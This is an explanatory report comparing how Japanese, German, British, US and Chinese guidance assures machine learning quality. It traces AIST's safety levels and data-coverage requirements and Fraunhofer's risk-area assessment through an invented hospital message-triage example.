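# How Japan, Germany, the UK, the US and China assure the quality of machine learning systems

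## What is being compared, and what do quality, assurance and residual risk mean?

Machine learning is a way of making software in which a program works out its behaviour from examples, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote down. Quality assurance for such software means deciding whether it is good enough to use, and giving other people grounds to believe so. Since about 2020 research institutes, standards bodies and governments have published a good deal of guidance on how to do this, and much of the influential work comes from five countries. The main authors are:

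- in Japan, the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a public research institute;
- in Germany, the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS and the Federal Office for Information Security (the German BSI);
- in the UK, the University of York and the government;
- in the US, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST);
- in China, the national committee for cybersecurity standards.

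Some of these documents rely mostly on careful development, and others on tests of the finished system. This difference could reflect national schools of thought, or the documents could serve different purposes. To tell which, readers need to know what each document is and how it uses a few common words.

### The hospital example

The comparison uses an invented example of a hospital that receives 50,000 written messages a year from its patients. Of these, 1,000 are urgent, such as a report of fever and a swollen wound a week after an operation. The other 49,000 are routine, such as questions about parking or requests for appointments and repeat prescriptions. The hospital wants a service that sorts messages into urgent and routine piles so that nurses can open the urgent ones first. The service's developers buy a language model, a program that another company has trained on large amounts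 of text. They then fine-tune it, which means they continue its training on old messages that nurses have labelled "urgent" or "routine". A real service like this might well fall under medical device law, but the example leaves sector law aside because the report compares general frameworks.

The bought-in model is a foundation model, meaning a model trained on broad data that others adapt to many uses. AIST points out in *生成 AI 品質マネジメントガイドライン* (2025), its guideline on generative AI, that the maker of a foundation model cannot determine what people will finally use it for. The firm that builds a service on top did not take part in the original training and can manage quality only from the adaptation stage onwards. Only the maker knows some of what the hospital's developers need to know, such as the character of the training data. In *機械学習品質マネジメントにおける AI の新潮流への対応*, an annex to its older guideline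 on machine learning, AIST advises choosing a model whose maker discloses enough information, if one exists.

### Why ordinary software testing falls short

Conventional quality control rests on a specification. Konishi, Oiwa and Seo (2022) describe the process in *機械学習品質マネジメントの体系化に向けて*, an article about AIST's programme. People write down what the software must do, refine the description until no detail is left open, then test every detail, working up from the smallest parts to the whole. Machine learning is attractive because it produces software too complex for anyone to specify, using a mass of data in place of the specification. As a result, testers have no specification against which to check some parts of the finished product. In *SQuaRE 品質モデルの AI へのマッピング* (2022), two engineers at the electronics company NEC give a slightly different account, in which the specification still exists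 but is embedded in the examples.

At the hospital, a rule such as "mark every message containing the words *chest pain* as urgent" would be easy to test but of little use. A message with those words may be a request for a copy of last year's test results, while an urgent one may contain no medical terms. Nobody can write a full list of what makes a message urgent, so the developers rely on the nurses' labels. If two nurses would have labelled the same message differently, the examples contradict each other and nobody can settle which label is right. The "ground truth", the correct answer used to score a system, may be unavailable or may not exist, which NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) lists among the ways AI risks differ from those of traditional software.

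Writing rules by hand also makes programmers think about every condition, because they must write code for each one. AIST's *機械学習品質マネジメントガイドライン* (2023), the fourth edition of its general guideline on machine learning, observes that training from data lets developers skip this analysis. Rare conditions then get no attention unless somebody looks for them in the design stage. For example, the hospital's old messages might include hardly any from parents writing about a newborn, and no step in the training would require anyone to notice.

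The messages a system receives can also change after release, for example when the hospital redesigns its web form or a new drug brings side effects that no old message mentions. Engineers who write software by hand can to some extent reason about situations they have not yet met, but AIST warns that a system built from existing data may fail to adapt to a large change in its inputs. Retraining is the obvious remedy, but it can make the system worse at things it used to get right. AIST therefore treats development and operation as one continuous process, though it still wants a certain level of quality from the first day of use.

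Testing is still useful. The hospital's service gives one of two answers, so its developers can set aside some labelled messages, run the model on them and count the mistakes, which is far easier than judging a system that writes free text. But it is doubtful how much such a count can prove alone. AIST considers it difficult to manage quality adequately by sampling a trained model's answers without analysing the data behind it. For reused models in less demanding applications, it allows developers to treat the old data as a black box and concentrate on testing, but still advises them to get as much detail about the data as they can. One reason is that a simple score will not reveal whether someone has deliberately put corrupted examples into the training data, so developers need some assurance about where the data came from. AIST's position suits a model that a firm has trained from scratch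 for one purpose, but it is much harder to satisfy at the hospital, where another company owns most of the training data.

### What the words mean

*Quality* is the degree to which a system meets its requirements. NIST defines *risk* as a combination of the probability of an event and the size of its consequences. Those consequences can be good or bad, but engineers generally use "risk" only for bad ones, and that sense is more useful here.

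Quality and risk overlap only partly. AIST notes in a footnote to its generative AI guideline that usefulness is part of quality, yet people seldom count a lack of usefulness as a risk. It adds that discussions of quality pay little attention to harm from products that meet their requirements. Suppose the hospital's contract requires the service to put 98 per cent of messages into the correct pile. A model that marks every message "routine" meets this requirement, because 49,000 of the 50,000 messages are routine, but it leaves 1,000 patients with urgent problems waiting behind routine enquiries.

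The requirement was a bad one, and the hospital should have set a separate target for urgent messages. But people can only write requirements against harms they have thought of, and some harms come from what people do around the system. Nurses who have learned to trust the urgent pile may read the routine one less carefully than before, which no target for the model's accuracy would reveal. NIST, following the standard ISO 9000, defines *validation* as confirmation by objective evidence that the requirements for a specific intended use have been fulfilled. Validation therefore depends on how well someone has described the *intended use*, meaning the purpose, users and setting for which a system is designed and assessed.

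*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after all protective measures have been taken. Suppose a better model finds 950 of the 1,000 urgent messages and leaves 50 in the routine pile. As a protective measure, a nurse skims that pile every evening and finds 40 of them. Ten urgent messages a year still go unnoticed until a later day. The residual risk is the likelihood and severity of harm to those ten patients, plus any harm to the other 40 from a delay of several hours. *Risk tolerance* is the amount of residual risk that an organisation or a society will accept, which can't be calculated from these figures. NIST asks providers to document residual risk because users and other affected people bear it. It also warns that trying to eliminate all risk can backfire by wasting effort needed for more serious risks.

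The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes *assurance* as ways to "measure, evaluate and communicate" how trustworthy an AI system is. The developer, the organisation that deploys the system or an outside firm can do this. Communication is essential to the definition. If the hospital's developers test their model thoroughly and show nobody the results, the service may be of high quality, but the nurses and patients have no assurance of it.

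*Process assurance* is confidence drawn from how a system was designed, built and managed. The hospital, for example, can show its written rules for labelling, the names of those who checked the data for missing groups of patients, and a plan for what happens when the error rate climbs. *Outcome assurance* is confidence drawn from the measured behaviour of the finished system, such as the share of urgent messages it finds in a fresh sample. Most of the documents call for both, in different proportions. NIST calls its framework "outcome-focused", meaning that it lists results for organisations to reach by whatever route they choose. Many of those results concern how an organisation runs itself, so a framework that is outcome-focused in this sense can still provide mostly process assurance.

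### Two standards in the background

Several of the documents lean on older or broader international standards, and two come up repeatedly.

IEC 61508 is the basic standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly, such as a sensor that halts a press when a hand comes near. Engineers analyse the hazards, decide which safety functions the equipment needs and give each function a *safety integrity level* (SIL) from 1 to 4. A higher level sets a lower permitted failure rate and requires stricter development methods. The standard was developed around hardware and conventionally written software, which leaves a gap for machine learning that AIST offers its guideline to partly fill. Under the guideline, developers first check whether a system needs a safety function of roughly SIL 1 or above, the point at which injury to people is no longer negligible.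 If so, IEC 61508 or an equivalent standard takes priority, and AIST's methods supplement or replace parts of it only for the learned component.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits that an organisation uses to govern its work with AI. An outside body can certify that an organisation meets the standard. Such certification is a form of *conformity assessment*, which is a check by the maker or an outside body that a product or organisation meets a stated standard or law. The certificate is evidence about the organisation, so the hospital could earn one and still run a model that misses urgent messages, although one hopes a well-run organisation would find out sooner.

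### The five sets of documents

Japan's entry consists of AIST's general guideline and its newer companion for generative AI. The latest edition of the general guideline exists only in Japanese. AIST's *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* page lists the English version as "to be published", so the third edition is the latest available in English. Germany's central text is the assessment catalogue of Fraunhofer IAIS. The German BSI has also issued catalogues, including one for AI services in the cloud. The UK has two separate documents. The University of York's AMLAS is a method for building a *safety case* for a machine-learned component. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The government's roadmap is a plan for the market in outside checks.

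The US text is the NIST framework, which is under revision according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page. The revision follows a July 2025 White House instruction to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change, according to NIST's online *Executive Summary*. An executive order of 29 September 2026 also tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", though existing legal definitions stand for now, as Dickey reports in *AI by any other name?*. NIST's topic page on AI is already titled *Super intelligence*. China's text is the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which sets security requirements for generative AI services.

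| Country | Author and document | Current version | Legal force | Object assessed | Intended reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | AIST, general guideline | 4th edition, 12 December 2023 | None; binds only those who adopt it | Machine-learned component | Service providers and system developers |
| Japan | AIST, generative AI guideline | 1st edition, 26 May 2025 | None; binds only those who adopt it | Application built on a generative model | Mainly firms building on other companies' models |
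| Germany | Fraunhofer IAIS, assessment catalogue | 2021 | None | Whole AI application | Developers and assessors |
| UK | University of York, AMLAS | First issued 2021 | None | Machine-learned component and the safety argument for it | Safety engineers and assessors |
| UK | UK government, roadmap | 3 September 2025 | Policy paper | No system; the market for assurance | Assurance firms and their customers |
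| US | NIST, AI RMF | Version 1.0, January 2023 | None; voluntary | An organisation's management of AI risk | Anyone who designs, develops, deploys, evaluates or uses AI |
| China | National standard GB/T 45654-2025 | In force since 1 November 2025 | Recommended standard, tied in practice to compulsory registration | Generative AI service offered to the public | Service providers and assessors |

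These documents differ in kind. Three are methods for engineers (the two AIST guidelines and AMLAS), one is a catalogue for examining an application, one is a guide for managers, one is a policy paper, and the Chinese standard is close to an admission test for services. At the hospital, they would apply to different things. AIST's general guideline would be used by the people who fine-tuned the model, while the Fraunhofer catalogue would also cover the screen on which nurses see the result. NIST's framework would concern the hospital's managers as much as its developers. The British roadmap concerns only the firms that the hospital might hire to check the sorting service, not the service itself. The Chinese standard fits the case badly because it was written for services that generate text or pictures for the public, and this one produces a single label for a nurse.

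## How does Japan's AIST guideline turn an intended use into quality requirements?

AIST's general guideline lets developers work backwards from what a product is for to what they must do with their data and model. According to AIST, quality managers and AI developers from more than ten Japanese companies have met almost weekly since 2018 to work on it. Yoshiki Seo, who started the research project, said in a presentation for AIST in November 2025 that businesses have to take risks to use AI, and that he wanted to give them a standard of the form "do this much and it's OK". The guideline uses levels to set how much is enough for a given product. Developers choose a level for each kind of quality, then look up the work that goes with it.

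### Three layers of quality

The AIST guideline separates quality into three layers. *Quality in use* is what the whole system must provide to the people who use it. *External quality* is what the rest of the system needs from the machine-learned component. *Internal quality* covers the component's own properties, which developers can measure or build in. Developers work on internal quality to reach the external quality they need, and external quality supports quality in use.

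One of AIST's examples is a self-driving car. The quality in use is that the car does not hit obstacles in any conditions in which it may drive. The module that identifies objects in the camera image must therefore identify them correctly in all expected weather and at all times of day, which is its external quality. This depends on internal properties such as training data that covers all those conditions.

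At the hospital, the quality in use might be that a patient with an urgent problem hears from a nurse in time. The external quality is that the model puts urgent messages in the urgent pile, and the internal properties include having enough labelled examples of each kind of urgent message. AIST considers it unrealistic to guarantee that a learned component will always behave safely, and expects many designers to put a "safety valve" in the ordinary software around it. The hospital could, for example, add a fixed rule that puts every message a patient sends in the first week after an operation in the urgent pile, whatever the model's output.

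AIST does not specify quality in use, because it differs from one application to the next. The hospital has to work it out from its own analysis of what could go wrong. For external quality, AIST lists four aspects:

- *risk avoidance*, meaning that the component avoids wrong outputs that would injure people or cost them money;
- *AI performance*, meaning how useful the outputs are, usually on average;
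- *fairness*, which AIST defines narrowly as not treating cases differently because of differences that the requirements do not mention;
- *privacy*, meaning proper handling of personal information, including anything that an outsider could extract from the trained model.

Security affects all four aspects, since an attacker who tampers with the inputs or the training data can damage any of them. When the aspects conflict, AIST normally puts the ones that society demands ahead of business aims, so developers may have to accept less performance than they could technically achieve.

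An external quality level is a target. AIST does not assume that anyone can directly measure whether a component has reached it, so most of the guideline deals with internal properties.

### How developers choose a level

Risk avoidance has seven AI safety levels (AISL): 0, 0.1, 0.2, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The top four roughly match SIL 1 to 4 in IEC 61508. That standard leaves all smaller risks in a single class with no SIL, and AIST splits this class into three because many machine learning products, such as online services, can do only slight harm. For injuries, the level depends on how bad the expected harm is and whether a person can prevent it:

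| Worst expected harm | Nobody can prevent it | Someone monitoring the system can prevent it | Someone must always confirm or operate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or more people killed | IEC 61508 first | IEC 61508 first | IEC 61508 first |
| Injury with lasting disability | IEC 61508 first | AISL 2 | AISL 1 |
| Serious injury | IEC 61508 first | AISL 1 | AISL 0.2 |
| Minor injury | AISL 1 | AISL 0.2 | AISL 0.1 |
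| Minor injury that the victim could easily avoid | AISL 0.2 | AISL 0.2 | AISL 0.1 |

"IEC 61508 first" means that developers apply that standard, or its equivalent in their industry, and convert the resulting SIL to the AISL with the same number. A second table assigns AISLs for financial harm. A trivial loss of profit gets AISL 0.1 if a person confirms every decision, while a threat to the company's survival gets AISL 4 if nobody can step in.

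A hospital patient with an infected wound could die if nobody read the message for days. That puts the sorting service in the top row whatever checks the nurses do, so the hospital must start with IEC 61508 or a medical equivalent. If that analysis gives SIL 1, the service is assigned AISL 1. If the hospital had instead called the worst outcome a serious injury, the table alone would have given AISL 1 with the nurse's evening check, or AISL 0.2 if a nurse confirmed every decision. Much therefore depends on how the hospital describes the worst case. The table also omits how often the harm is likely to happen, but AIST lets developers adjust the level through a risk assessment where the applicable standard varies it with frequency.

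The level can change after launch. If the nurses dropped their evening check after a good first year, the service might move one column to the left. AIST wants developers to change the quality target at the same time as the supervision.

Performance has three levels (AIPL), which grade how binding a target is, not how high. AIPL 2 applies if the product depends on reaching a stated figure, or if a contract makes that figure a condition of acceptance. AIPL 1 applies if the developers need only make their best effort to reach the target, for instance because the release date matters more or they plan to improve the product during a trial. AIPL 0 applies if they are still finding out what to measure. The hospital's contract requires 98 per cent, which makes its service AIPL 2, even though a useless model could reach that figure.

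Fairness also has three levels (AIFL). A product is AIFL 2 if laws or social guidelines demand equal treatment, or if it handles personal data and its output directly affects people's rights. It is AIFL 1 if developers can state a clear requirement to avoid bias, or if the public might reject it because nobody could explain its fairness. AIFL 0 covers products that have no fairness requirement, those where unequal results are justified, and those that need high performance in every case rather than equal performance. In AIST's example, a system that gets better at spotting one kind of mechanical damage should not be made worse to match its performance on other kinds.

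The hospital's service handles personal data, and a patient's place in the queue arguably affects their right to care, so AIFL 2 seems the safer choice. The mechanical damage example also applies. Suppose the service finds 97 per cent of urgent messages from fluent writers but only 80 per cent of those from people writing in a second language. The hospital should raise the lower figure, because reducing the higher one to 80 per cent would gain nothing.

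Privacy also has three levels, based on what the law requires and whether developers need extra technical protection against someone identifying people in the data. For security, which has no levels, developers assess the threats and choose countermeasures according to how much they need the other four qualities.

### The fourteen internal properties

The levels determine how much work developers must do on 14 internal properties, which AIST arranges in five groups. Seven of the properties concern the data and its design, and only three concern the trained model.

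**Group A: analysis and design.** Developers first study the background of the problem (A-0), such as the hazards or the social causes of unfair treatment. They then list the conditions the component will meet (A-1) and decide which combinations of conditions the data must include (A-2). The evidence is a written risk analysis and the list of conditions, with the reasons for each choice. AIST does not want the list to be as long as possible, since a complete list would make machine learning unnecessary. But developers use the same list to collect data, train the model and test it, so they may discover a missing condition only in the final system test or in real use.

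**Group B** covers the dataset, which needs enough examples of every listed case (B-1, coverage) in roughly the proportions found in real life (B-2, uniformity). Each item must also be valid (B-3), which means accurate, recent, from a trustworthy source and consistently labelled. B-4 adds measures for fairness and privacy. Much of the evidence is records of where the data came from and how people labelled it. At the hospital, the nurses would need written rules for what counts as urgent, and either a shared standard or a second person to check the labels. For more demanding products, the developers must also document how much disagreement between labellers they will accept.

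**Group C** concerns the trained model. Correctness (C-1) means the model gives the expected answers on the data that developers have collected. They must set the pass mark in advance, including how many errors of each kind they will tolerate, so the hospital would set one limit for missed urgent messages and another for false alarms. Stability (C-2) means the model also behaves as expected on inputs outside that data, and that a trivial change such as a spelling mistake does not reverse its answer. C-3 covers fairness, privacy and security in the model itself.

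**Group D** concerns the software. D-1 says that the programs that train and run the model must work correctly within their limits of memory and time. D-2 covers problems, mainly security ones, that developers cannot solve through the data or the model and must handle in the surrounding code. Most of the evidence for this group is the same as for any other software.

**Group E** covers operation. The operator monitors the system and keeps records (E-0), and maintains its quality as conditions change or developers retrain the model (E-1). The records let the operator explain what happened and help developers find the cause of a fault.

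### How the requirements tighten: data coverage

Most of the properties have three levels of requirement, Lv 1 to Lv 3. A product at AISL 0.1 needs at least Lv 1, one at AISL 0.2 needs at least Lv 2, and one at AISL 1 needs Lv 3. For performance, AIPL 1 leads to Lv 1 and AIPL 2 to Lv 2. Fairness usually follows the same pattern as performance, but AIST raises the requirement for coverage by one level because skewed data is a major cause of unfair results. The hospital's service therefore needs Lv 3 for coverage both because it is at AISL 1 and because it is at AIFL 2. Extra checks by nurses might lower its AISL, but it would still need Lv 3 because of its AIFL.

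Before anyone can check coverage, the developers need a list of cases. Suppose they describe the messages by symptom (six kinds), writer (patient, parent or other carer), the patient's age (newborn, child, adult or over 75), language (fluent or not) and time since the last hospital visit (four ranges). This gives 6 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 4 = 576 combinations. With 1,000 urgent messages a year, the combinations would average fewer than two urgent examples each, and many would have none.

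Nobody can fill a grid of this size, so AIST borrows pair-wise coverage from software testing. At Lv 2, the data must pair each especially important risk factor with each value of every other attribute. If the hospital's developers treat newborns as such a factor, they need 6 + 3 + 2 + 4 = 15 pairs, instead of the 144 full combinations that involve a newborn. One pair is impossible because newborns do not write messages, which leaves 14, and a single message can count towards several of them. AIST asks developers to write down impossible combinations so that people can tell later whether a gap in the data is harmless. At Lv 3, the developers must choose a criterion for coverage and justify it, and for a grave risk they might require combinations of three.

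Once they have the list, the work on coverage itself grows with the level:

| Level | What developers must do | Example: messages about newborns |
|---|---|---|
| Lv 1 | Choose sources and sampling methods that should avoid bias, and record them. Check that each case has enough data. If one does not, relax the criterion and note what to check in system tests. | Take messages from every department and season, then count them. |
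| Lv 2 | Also estimate how often each case occurs, compare the data with the estimate, and look for skew within each case. | Expect about 500 a year, and check that they do not all come from one clinic. |
| Lv 3 | Also obtain some measure of coverage within each case, for example by predicting how other features will be distributed and analysing any difference. | Predict what share will arrive at night, and explain any gap between the prediction and the data. |

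Developers thus move from collecting data carefully to comparing it with what they expected, and then to measuring it. Even at Lv 3, AIST sets no minimum number of examples and no limit on skew, so two teams could both meet the requirement with quite different data. For coverage at least, the guideline specifies activities and records, and developers have to decide for themselves what result is good enough.

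Coverage can also conflict with uniformity. Suppose the hospital receives ten urgent messages about newborns a year, or one in every 5,000 messages. To collect 100 of them in natural proportions, it would need 500,000 messages, or ten years' worth. Developers can give the model extra examples of the rare case instead, but it may then do worse on common ones. AIST's advice depends on the system's purpose. Developers of a self-driving car for Tokyo need extra pictures of traffic lights in snow, even though it snows there only a day or two a year. A shop there that forecasts its sales may earn less if its model gives too much weight to those days.

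### Where the method runs out

The guideline specifies no stricter requirements above AISL 1. For AISL 2 to 4, AIST says only that it will consider later what to add to Lv 3. If a component would need AISL 3 or 4, AIST tells developers to change the design of the whole system instead. That advice is sensible, but the guideline is still least complete for the most dangerous uses.

Even AISL 1 may be hard to meet, because it calls for Lv 3 stability. At that level, developers must guarantee some level of reliable behaviour on data outside their datasets, for instance by proving that no small change to an input will alter the model's answer. In 2023, AIST described the techniques for this as still at the research stage. The hospital could not count on meeting the requirement, so its best option might be to have nurses confirm more of the model's decisions, which would lower the level the service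 needed.

AIST wrote the guideline mainly for supervised learning, in which people give the model examples labelled with the right answers, as the nurses do. Developers can extend the ideas to other methods if they can supply right answers for at least part of the test data. For example, engineers can specify which movements a machine must never make, even if it learns how to work by trial and error.

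The guideline excludes tasks for which the builder cannot supply the right answers. AIST's example is a game program that plays better than its maker. The maker can easily measure the program's overall performance by counting its wins, but nobody can label the best move in each position, and much of the work in groups B and C relies on such labels. AIST believes these tasks need a different approach, starting with what it means to state a requirement for them.

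Before development starts, people must decide what counts as an ethically acceptable judgement. The AIST guideline helps only with building a system that makes such judgements reliably. It also omits the organisational planning, responsibilities and resources that the general standard ISO 9001 includes in quality management.

### What the generative AI guideline changes

Foundation models required a change to the central step of this method, which Yutaka Oiwa of AIST described in slides from May 2026. With ordinary software, people write a program to match the specification. Under the 2020 guideline, they build a dataset to match the specification and then train a model on it. A foundation model does not match any specification, so under the 2025 guideline developers add guardrails around it that match one.

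The 2025 text therefore applies quality management to the system that uses the foundation model rather than to the model itself, which has no fixed purpose to judge it against. AIST traces the demands for usefulness, safety and security to what the provider wants to achieve, and those for privacy, copyright and fairness to law or social agreement. It takes these demands as given and explains how to meet them.

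The list of qualities is also new. AIST adapts it from SQuaRE, the ISO/IEC 25000 series of software quality standards, for systems built on language models. In its 2023 guideline, AIST saw no clear correspondence between SQuaRE and its own scheme for learned components. The new list has ten main characteristics: satisfaction of requirements, reliability, interaction with users, security, safety, privacy, fairness, efficiency, portability and maintainability. Most of these are divided further. For example, reliability includes consistency of outputs, and safety includes the ability to fail without causing harm.

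AIST then sets out measures for each part of the system, including the language model, the prompts, the filters on inputs and outputs, the connections to outside services, the screen that users see, and any component that looks up documents for the model. The hospital's developers could use an input filter to catch messages containing instructions aimed at the model. An output filter could reject any answer other than "urgent" or "routine" and pass the message to a nurse. Neither filter requires access to the bought-in model's internals.

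Despite its broad title, the 2025 text deals mainly with four of the 13 risks listed in an international report for the 2024 AI summit in Seoul: faulty products, unfairness, loss of privacy and breach of copyright. It does not treat malicious use in detail, because people who intend harm can ignore a voluntary guideline. It discusses effects on society as a whole, including loss of control over AI, only in general terms. Some of these effects, such as those on jobs, come from systems that meet their requirements, so better quality management would not prevent them.

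The hospital needs both guidelines because it uses a generative model to choose between two labels. For such a system, AIST states that the 2023 guidance on designing test data and running tests applies unchanged, while the 2025 guideline helps with making a general-purpose model do the particular job. So the developers can take the 14 newborn cases, the coverage checks and the pass marks from the 2023 guideline, and the filters and prompts from the 2025 one. They can also apply the data requirements in group B to the old messages they use for fine-tuning, but not to the original model's training data. They will therefore have to rely on good test results more than AIST originally intended.

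### Pictures and text together

AIST's *Multimodal AI Quality Management Guideline*, dated 30 March 2026, covers systems that take text and still images as input and usually produce text. AIST prepared it under a contract from NEDO, a Japanese public agency that funds technology research. On 28 May, NEDO, AIST, two companies and the University of the Ryukyus announced it as part of a larger AI safety package, according to Washinmura's *An AI Safety Foundation to Support Safe Collaboration Between Humans and AI* (2026).

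The document keeps the three layers of quality and returns to the external qualities of 2023. Its main addition is a scale for how well a system connects what a picture shows with what a text says. Suppose the hospital let patients attach photographs, and the service wrote a one-line summary for the nurse:

- Level 1 concerns whether something is present and what kind of thing it is. Is there a wound in the picture?
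- Level 2 concerns which features belong to which object. Is the wound red, or the blanket next to it?
- Level 3 concerns relations between things. Does the redness extend beyond the stitches?
- Level 4 concerns abstract judgement. Does the wound look infected?

Unlike the AISL scale, which describes how much harm a failure would do, these levels describe how difficult the task is. AIST advises developers to require only the levels that the job needs, and to use Level 4 only if they cannot avoid it. Where possible, they should break an abstract judgement down into things that someone can check. The hospital, for example, could ask for a description of colour, swelling and discharge, and let the nurse decide whether there is an infection.

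AIST also wants developers to test the connection between picture and text only on what both can show, and to assess everything else separately. A photograph can confirm that a wound is red, but not that it hurts or that the patient had a fever last night. If testers marked the summary wrong for failing to find a fever in the picture, they would reject a good system.

Because most firms buy the underlying model, the document emphasizes acceptance tests before launch and records afterwards. For each result, the operator keeps an identifier for the input, the versions of the prompt and the model, the sources consulted, the output, the filter result, and the reasons for the final decision, including any human intervention. These records allow someone to trace later how the system reached a result under the same conditions. When the supplier updates the model, developers repeat the tests and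 keep a way to return to the old version.

The AIST guideline does not cover systems that act repeatedly on their own or change things in the outside world, and it leaves the security of multimodal systems to the next edition. For the details of ordinary quality management, it refers readers to the 2023 and 2025 guidelines. Japan's AI safety institute (AISI) devotes an appendix of its *Data Quality Management Guidebook* (2026) to the 2023 guideline, so that text remains a working reference even though it was written mainly for models that firms train themselves.

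## How does the German approach judge whether an AI application is trustworthy?

Developers using Germany's Fraunhofer catalogue start from a list of possible harms, rather than from an intended use as in AIST's guideline. They finish with a written argument that the application is good enough, which an outsider can check, where AIST's process produces a list of tasks. Fraunhofer IAIS published the catalogue in German in July 2021 with support from the state of North Rhine-Westphalia. The English translation, *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz et al., 2023), is intended for developers who want to build a trustworthy application and assessors who have to examine one.

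Developers start with broad concerns such as fairness and narrow them down to criteria for their own application. They then collect evidence that the application meets those criteria and combine it into an overall judgment of whether the application is trustworthy.

### Describing the application

When an outside body assesses an application, the developers first give that body a short profile of it. They describe what the application does, its inputs and outputs, where people will use it and where they shouldn't, and how closely humans supervise it. They also name the kind of model and state whether it keeps learning after release.

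The profile helps define which parts of a system the assessor examines. Fraunhofer's method applies to the *AI application*, which means the model together with the software that prepares its inputs, checks its outputs and presents the results. In a self-driving car, for example, the software that checks a pedestrian detector's output for consistency is part of the application, but the route-planning module is not. At the hospital, the application would include the fine-tuned model, the fixed rule for patients who have just had an operation, and the screen that shows nurses the two piles, but not the appointment system.

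The method assumes that an application contains only one learned component. If the hospital added a second model to translate messages, its developers could assess each model separately, but they would have to work out for themselves how translation mistakes affect the sorting. The catalogue also leaves out ordinary code quality and hardware security because it supplements existing standards for conventional software.

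### Rating the need for protection

Developers next rate six dimensions as low, medium or high, according to how much damage a malfunction or a broken requirement could cause. Fraunhofer took this step from *IT-Grundschutz*, the German BSI's method for basic IT security. If developers rate a dimension low, they write down why and do no further work on it. They can never rate reliability low because, as Poretschkin and colleagues point out, a program that gave random answers could replace any application whose mistakes didn't matter.

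Reasonable ratings for the hospital's sorting service might be:

| Dimension | What it covers | Need | Reason at the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Nobody suffers an unjustified disadvantage | High | The label affects how soon a patient gets care |
| Autonomy and control | People and the application share the work sensibly, and people can step in | Medium | Nurses take the medical decisions but may trust the piles too much |
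| Transparency | Users and experts can understand, reproduce and check results | Medium | The hospital must be able to explain a missed message |
| Reliability | The model answers correctly, copes with small disturbances and recognises inputs it cannot handle | High | A missed message could cost a life |
| Safety and security | The surrounding software limits the damage from failures and resists tampering | High | If the service stopped, urgent messages could wait unseen |
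| Data protection | Personal data and trade secrets stay protected | High | The messages contain health information |

The fairness rating is debatable. Fraunhofer's examples of a high need include decisions on the type of medical treatment, and its examples of a medium need include speech recognition. High is the safer choice for the sorting service, because a patient whose message goes into the wrong pile gets treatment later. Its developers could still argue for medium, because the service decides only the order in which nurses read messages.

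The hospital therefore cannot drop any dimension. It could drop fairness for a program that predicts when its lifts will break down, because Fraunhofer lists machine failure prediction among the cases with a low need for fairness. Data protection would probably rate low too, which would make the assessment much shorter. In the general method, a high rating requires special attention but does not add a fixed set of tasks, as AIST's levels do.

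### From risks to evidence

The six dimensions contain 19 risk areas. Reliability has five, which cover ordinary inputs, disturbed inputs, inputs outside the application's range, the model's estimates of its own uncertainty, and change over time. Every dimension except autonomy and control has a separate area for change over time. This change can be *concept drift*, where the world changes, as when a new drug brings new side effects, or *model drift*, where the model changes because it keeps learning during use.

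Within each risk area, developers move from the risk to a judgement. For ordinary inputs at the hospital, the record might contain:

- **Risk and objective.** The main risk is that an urgent message lands in the routine pile. The objective describes the point at which the residual risk becomes acceptable, for example when no more than ten urgent messages a year stay unread until a later day.
- **Criteria.** The model must find at least 95 per cent of urgent messages and wrongly mark no more than 2 per cent of routine ones. The nurse's evening check must find at least 80 per cent of the urgent messages that the model missed.
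- **Measures.** The nurses follow written labelling rules. During training, the developers penalise a missed urgent message more heavily than a false alarm. The fixed rule catches messages from patients who have just had an operation, and each month a nurse reads a random sample of the routine pile.
- **Overall assessment.** The developers compare the evidence with the criteria and record every shortfall.

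At these rates, ten urgent messages a year go unread, the same number as in the earlier example. This just meets the objective. The urgent pile also contains 980 routine messages.

The four measures match the four places where Fraunhofer tells developers to look for solutions: the data, the model, the surrounding software and the operation of the finished application. Developers do not have to use every measure in the catalogue and may add their own, but together the measures must reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The list of risks is deliberately incomplete, so both developers and assessors must look for others.

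Each measure needs documentation, a test report, a description of a process, or some combination of them. A test report must give the score and describe the test data and how the developers ran the test. An assessor who saw only the score would not know how precise it was. If the hospital's model found 190 of 200 urgent messages in a test, it would score 95 per cent, but its true rate could plausibly lie between about 91 and 97 per cent.

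An assessor can judge whether the documents are plausible, complete and appropriate, or can run independent tests, which give a higher level of assurance. If the assessment takes place before release, the assessor considers only whether the planned processes would be sufficient, so the hospital could get a good verdict based on its monthly check before a nurse had done one. Fraunhofer wants any assessment during operation to find out whether such checks happen and whether they work.

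### Who sets the numerical targets

The developers in the example set the 95 per cent figure themselves. Fraunhofer avoids general minimum values because the catalogue has to suit every kind of machine learning application, and a threshold that is right for one would be too low or too strict for another. Developers choose the measure and the target range, and justify both for their intended use. An assessor then decides whether the justification is sound. Where no sensible number exists, developers can use a qualitative criterion.

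Some fields do have accepted figures. Poretschkin and colleagues cite a German roadmap for AI standards, which recommends a minimum BLEU score of 35 for machine translation of social media posts and 45 for medical letters. BLEU measures how closely a program's translation matches a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100. Developers of a translation program can start from those numbers, but nobody has agreed on an equivalent for sorting patients' messages.

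Even choosing what to measure can be hard. For fairness, developers first identify groups that the application might disadvantage, starting with those that German equal treatment law protects, such as people of a particular age, gender or ethnic origin. They add any other groups that matter in their setting, which at the hospital would include people writing in a second language. Then they decide what equal treatment means. The application could give each group the same mix of outputs, be equally accurate for each group, or treat similar individuals alike.

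Suppose patients over 75 send 10,000 of the hospital's messages, of which 600 are urgent, while everyone else sends 40,000, of which 400 are urgent. If the service had to mark 2 per cent of messages as urgent in each group, it would mark only 200 from the older patients and miss at least 400 urgent ones. If it instead had to find 95 per cent of the urgent messages in each group, it would find 570 from the older patients and 380 from the rest. The second criterion is better here. A university that wanted to offer places at the same rate to two groups of applicants might have reason to choose the first.

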